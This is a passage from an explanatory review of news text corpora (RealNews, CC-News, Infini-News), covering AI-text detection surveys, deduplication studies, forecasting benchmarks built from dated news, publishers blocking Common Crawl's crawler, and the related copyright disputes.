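Detectors have since become good enough for large surveys. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers through the commercial detector Pangram. It labelled 9.1% of them as wholly or partly AI-written. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

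Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, but they also ran a check that doesn't rely on the company's own accuracy figures. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when almost nobody had access to ChatGPT. That false alarm rate of 0.1% is far too low to explain the 9.1%. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) tested three other detectors on about 17,000 *Washington Post* articles from 2012 to 2017, and they correctly classified between 97.03% and 99.96% of the articles as human-written.

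Old articles can show how often a detector wrongly flags human writing, but not how much machine-written text it misses, which varies with the generator. *C-ReD* (2026), a set of Chinese-language tests that includes news, scores detectors on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. One detector, Fast-DetectGPT, scored 0.98 on news by GPT-3.5 and 0.41 on news by DeepSeek-R1. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), a classifier missed 23% of texts by GPT-5.2 but under 1% of those by DeepSeek V3.2. It had not been trained on text from either model. At least some detectors still have the weakness that Zellers and colleagues found when they withheld samples.

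Readers are probably not much help in detecting machine-written news. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people and found no significant difference between their ratings of human and machine-written news. But about 98% of the texts were machine-written, leaving very few human ones for comparison.

Authorship and accuracy are related but separate questions. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human. They found fabricated or incorrect claims in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones, so a reader who assumed that every AI-labelled article was false would have wrongly dismissed 59 of them.

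A corpus built today by the RealNews method would contain some AI-written text. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found signs of AI authorship in 10% of the English pages it sampled from Common Crawl's July 2026 data, and in over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, had counted 3,006 AI content farms by March 2026. A list of approved domains would keep out many of these sites, but not AI-written articles in established newspapers.

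### Duplicates in RealNews

The main measured flaw in RealNews is that it still contains near-duplicate articles. To remove duplicates, the team computed a hash, a short numerical fingerprint, from the first 100 characters of each article and discarded any article whose hash had already occurred. This catches identical copies but misses copies with different openings, and newspapers often print the same agency report with small changes at the top. In another news corpus, two copies of a story were identical except that one began "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other "(AP)".

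Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, looked for what this method had missed. They first compared whole articles by their sequences of five consecutive words, using the measure

overlap = sequences in both articles / sequences in either article

If two articles have 500 distinct sequences each and share 450, the overlap is 450/550, or 0.82. Computing this for every pair among 31 million articles would take too long, so Lee and colleagues used MinHash, which estimates the overlap from a small sample of hashed sequences. They then confirmed likely matches by counting the edits needed to turn one article into the other. In a separate search, they used a suffix array, the same kind of sorted index that Infini-News uses, to find every passage of at least 50 tokens that occurred more than once.

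| | RealNews | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples that are near-duplicates | 13.63% | 3.04% |
| Training tokens in repeated 50-token passages | 19.4% | 7.18% |
| Validation examples with a near-duplicate in training | 14.35% | 4.60% |

C4, the general web corpus behind T5, had gone through more thorough deduplication, but it also contains less syndicated journalism.

A model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated in its training data. Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4 and on versions with the duplicates removed. After one pass over the data, 1.9% of the tokens generated by the model trained on the original C4 were in passages of 50 tokens or more copied from its training text, compared with less than 0.2% for the other models. In 25,000 articles generated by Grover-Mega, 1.38% of the tokens were in passages copied from RealNews. Duplicates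 are a likely cause, but there is no Grover trained on a deduplicated corpus for comparison, and Grover's 20 passes over the same text would also make copying more likely.

Duplicates also inflate test scores, since a model does better on articles that nearly match ones in its training data. Grover-Mega's perplexity was 7.68 on validation articles with a near-duplicate in training and 9.45 on those without. Over the whole validation set it was 9.15, so the overlap lowered the measured perplexity by about 3%. This error is too small to change any of the conclusions about Grover.

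### When removing duplicates hurts

Lee and colleagues reported no disadvantages from deduplication and recommended doing it strictly. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that deduplicating across many crawls can bring little benefit. While building FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus, from 96 Common Crawl releases, they started with the newest release and removed from each older one anything that matched a page already kept. This eliminated up to 90% of the oldest releases, but models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained with all the duplicates.

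To find out why, Penedo and colleagues took a release from 2013 and trained one model on the tenth that had survived and another on the discarded text, after removing duplicates within it. The discarded text produced the better model. The surviving pages contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Good pages tend to stay online and appear in many crawls, so keeping only the newest copy removes them from the older releases and leaves the worse pages. Removing duplicates only within each release improved the models. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit comes from eliminating pages with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing pages with fewer than about 100 copies can do harm.

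This is consistent with the findings on memorisation, because Penedo and colleagues measured scores on general benchmarks, not copying. But it complicates the advice for news, where an important agency report may have dozens of copies but seldom hundreds of thousands. For *FineWeb2* (2025), the multilingual successor, the team compromised by keeping one copy of each document across all the crawls in a language and recording how many there were, so that they can repeat widely copied documents in training by a chosen amount. The Graz team left every copy in Infini-News.

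## Later uses of the corpora and publishers' objections

Facebook AI used CC-News in 2019 because it needed a lot of English text, but several projects since 2024 have used the archive because its articles have dates. Researchers can use news published after a language model's training ends to test how well it predicts events it has never read about. CC-News suits this purpose because the crawler records when it fetched each page, and the saved text doesn't change afterwards.

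### Forecasting questions from old news

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues used CC-News to train OpenForecaster, a model that predicts news events. They needed thousands of questions with known answers. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, supply relatively few, and most are yes-or-no questions that a model can often get right by guessing. Because their training method rewards correct answers, it also rewards bad reasoning when the model guesses correctly. News articles can supply harder questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025.

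The researchers also wanted to give the model only background reading from before each event. Search engines let users set a latest date, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, showed that later information still gets through. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January to September 2024. One result had a January date but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. Publishers update pages without changing the date, and an old article may have current headlines beside it. The ranking of results can also leak later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently ranked the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

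Chandak and colleagues avoided live search by taking the questions and background reading from saved articles. They started with 248,321 English articles from June 2023 to April 2025, published by *Forbes*, CNN, *Hindustan Times*, Deutsche Welle and *The Irish Times*. One language model wrote three questions about each article, with answers copied from the text. A second model discarded questions that the article didn't clearly answer and kept at most one per article. Over 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, so the second model rewrote or rejected most of these and a simple text search found the rest. The researchers also removed questions with numerical answers and those about events before 2024. This left 52,183 of the original 744,963 questions.

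They split a million CC-News articles into short passages and gave each model the five most relevant to each question as background reading. They used only articles published at least a month before the event, to allow for late reporting. The passages raised accuracy by 9% to 18%, depending on the model.

A fixed archive doesn't prevent every leak of later information. Chandak and colleagues chose the passages with a language model from 2025, which may have learned which details of a 2024 story later became important. Paleka and colleagues suggest using an older model or simple word matching. *LEAPS* (2026), a set of tests that includes forecasting, uses word matching to find CC-News articles from May 2026. It also relies on the crawl date, which is safer than the date printed on the page because an article saved on 24 May can't include anything that happened later.

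OpenForecaster, which has 8 billion parameters, had a better Brier score than a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025. The score rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence. However, some larger models gave more correct answers. Training the same starting model on unfiltered questions made it worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the questions' wording.

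Questions generated from news are also biased, whatever archive they come from, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Dai, Teehan and Ren generated 31,510 questions from CC-News and other news pages for *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024). One was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimated that more than 90% of the questions were too specific in this way. Even weak classifiers answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. The open-ended questions used to train OpenForecaster are harder to guess, but they can still imply that an event will happen, such as the appointment of a new prime minister.

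Any fixed set of questions loses its value once newer models have trained on the answers, but researchers can make a new set because CC-News keeps growing. *AlphaBet* (2026) applied a similar method to later articles and produced another 52,183 questions, about events between August 2025 and February 2026.

### Checking models and studying the media

Dated news can also help test whether a model's knowledge ends when its developer says it does. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. The model identified no meeting at first, but when they told it that its knowledge ran to November, it correctly answered 15 November. This doesn't prove that its knowledge extended past October, because newspapers had already discussed a possible visit that month and the answer may have been a guess.

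Lazzaroni and colleagues propose using Infini-News, their searchable version of CC-News, for larger tests of this kind, with questions sorted by whether the news appeared before or after a model's cutoff. They also suggest searching it for exact passages to check whether test material was in a model's training data. If that training data is secret, a match would show only that the passage was in CC-News, not that the developer trained the model on it.

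For media research, they suggest tracing a propaganda phrase through Russian and Ukrainian sites since 2022, or finding which outlet first published a quotation or statistic. Comparisons over time need care because the set of publishers in the archive changes. An online chart from the University of Graz shows how often a word occurs per million articles. This corrects for changes in the archive's size, but a word may still become rarer because newspapers that used it have blocked the crawler.

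### How many publishers block CCBot

Common Crawl's crawler identifies itself to websites as CCBot. A publisher can ask it to stay out by adding a rule to robots.txt that names CCBot and disallows every page, and Common Crawl says it complies with such requests. Southern, writing in Search Engine Journal, notes that blocking crawlers at the network level may work better. Surveys of robots.txt files miss those blocks. A rule against CCBot applies however the pages are later used, so a publisher can't use it to admit linguists and keep out AI companies.

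The monthly volume of CC-News fell from mid-2023, as many publishers began to block CCBot. OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot in August 2023, and in September Google announced Google-Extended, which lets sites opt out of AI training. Lazzaroni and colleagues think these announcements probably prompted the blocks. But they do not claim that the blocks caused the drop, since they did not compare each site's output with its crawler rules. Lost feeds and crawler faults could also have contributed.

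By early 2024, around 40% of the news sites tracked in the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers* were blocking Common Crawl. About three quarters of the sites were American. In 2026 the IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, reported a similar figure in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, 41.3% of the sites it checked. Common Crawl's CCBot was the most blocked of the crawlers it listed.

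Large publishers block more often. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* examined the 50 most visited news sites in each of the United States and Britain and found that 75% blocked CCBot. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, January 2026) reported that 79% of almost 100 leading sites in the two countries blocked at least one training crawler. Such blocks limited which outlets Chandak and colleagues could use in their test, and they had to leave out Reuters and the Associated Press.

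The blocks may also make the archive less reliable. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. If misinformation made up 10 of every 100 articles before the blocks, about 9 of those and 36 reputable articles would remain, doubling misinformation's share to 20%. This assumes that every block covered CCBot and that blocked sites published as much as the others. Not every site that bars an AI crawler bars CCBot, so the real effect is probably smaller, but nobody has measured it in CC-News.

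### Public pages and permission

Common Crawl defends its work by saying that it collects pages anyone can visit. Its director, Rich Skrenta, told *The Atlantic* that publishers who didn't want their articles on the internet shouldn't have put them there, according to PPC Land. Publishers reply that they never gave permission. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a cease-and-desist letter that Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, sent Common Crawl in June 2026. Digital Content Next's lawyers argue that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", so a publisher's silence is not consent. This is a good answer to Skrenta, because being free to read a page doesn't by itself give anyone the right to copy and distribute it.

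Reisner estimated in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl's archives contain millions of articles from publications that charge readers. Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl* points out that publishers leave the full text accessible to crawlers partly so that search engines can index it. Publishers do this to attract readers, and it hardly gives others permission to distribute the articles for free.

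### Removing old copies

Common Crawl also argues that publishers can opt out. It encourages them to use robots.txt, and since September 2025 it has published the legal opt-out requests it receives so that users of its data know about them (Common Crawl, 2025). The list includes the BBC, *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times*, and one entry covers more than 900 news sites.

A new rule in robots.txt doesn't affect pages that the crawler has already saved. *The New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, began asking in July 2024. In December 2024, Common Crawl's lawyer told the alliance that about 50% of its members' content was gone. Reisner later found many articles from the *Times* and the alliance's members still in the archives, and no sign that anyone had altered a content file since 2016. The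 search tool on Common Crawl's website showed "no captures" of nytimes.com in any crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained its articles.

Common Crawl denies lying to publishers. It says it can't edit WARC files after publication without breaking their integrity, so it leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools and indexes. It added that these tools were never meant to confirm a removal. This explains the misleading search results, but it also means that the old copies remain in the files. That is hard to reconcile with the lawyer's statement that half the Danish content was gone, unless the lawyer meant that it was hidden from search. Digital Content Next's lawyers are considering whether such assurances amount to misrepresentation.

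Reisner's evidence comes from the archives in general, but CC-News uses the same file format, so removing old pages would be just as difficult. Hiding pages from a search tool would achieve even less, because researchers usually download whole CC-News files and search them on their own machines. Common Crawl also cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

### Research and commercial use

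Common Crawl defends open collection by citing more than 10,000 research papers that refer to its data. Its *Submission to the UK's Copyright and AI Consultation* (2025) mentions work on translation and public health. The publishers object mainly to companies using the archive to build commercial products. In its letter, Digital Content Next accuses Common Crawl of knowingly helping these companies create products that compete with the publishers' own.

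The News/Media Alliance, another American trade group, wrote to Common Crawl in April 2026. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported that 20 publishers had joined the effort, including CNN, NBC and *USA Today*. The Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* argues that the free archive makes it harder for publishers to sell licences to AI developers. The group wants Common Crawl to delete articles on request and ban the use of its archive for AI. The ban, if read literally, would also cover academic projects such as OpenForecaster.

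OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023. Common Crawl says that donations from AI companies cover a small fraction of its needs and that no donor controls what it collects or removes. Skrenta rejected a suggestion that Common Crawl require users to credit their sources, which would have helped publishers find out who was using their work. He said that policing users wasn't Common Crawl's job.

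Skrenta played down the importance of any one publication, saying that other sites carry the same information. The experiment by Fan and colleagues partly supports this, since removing news publishers had a small effect. But other sites may have that information only because a newspaper reported it first, so the result doesn't show that publishers lose nothing.

### The law in the United States

AI companies argue that training is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Two California judges accepted this defence in June 2025, although one warned that such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected it for a company that had copied legal summaries to train a competing search tool, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026). *The New York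 Times*, which says Common Crawl made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix, has sued OpenAI, and the case was still pending in November, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, 2026).

These cases concern companies that train models, while Common Crawl copies and distributes web pages. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports on a newer suit closer to Common Crawl's situation, in which *The New York Times* and a group of regional newspapers accuse Brave Software of selling scraped articles to AI companies. A ruling against Brave might not settle Common Crawl's position, because Common Crawl doesn't charge for its data.

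### Restricted access to Infini-News

The Graz team tried to keep CC-News useful for research while limiting other uses. Anyone who wants the article text must state their institutional affiliation and research purpose and agree to use it only for academic work. The public search service returns the locations of matching articles but not their text. Researchers can therefore publish a list of article identifiers, which others with access can use to rebuild the same collection without anyone redistributing the articles.

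The restrictions don't give publishers a say in whether their articles are included. Lazzaroni and colleagues leave users responsible for obeying the law and acknowledge that the publishers keep their copyright. The corpus already had about 30,000 downloads a month in 2026. A company that doesn't qualify for access can still download the original pages from Common Crawl and extract the text itself.
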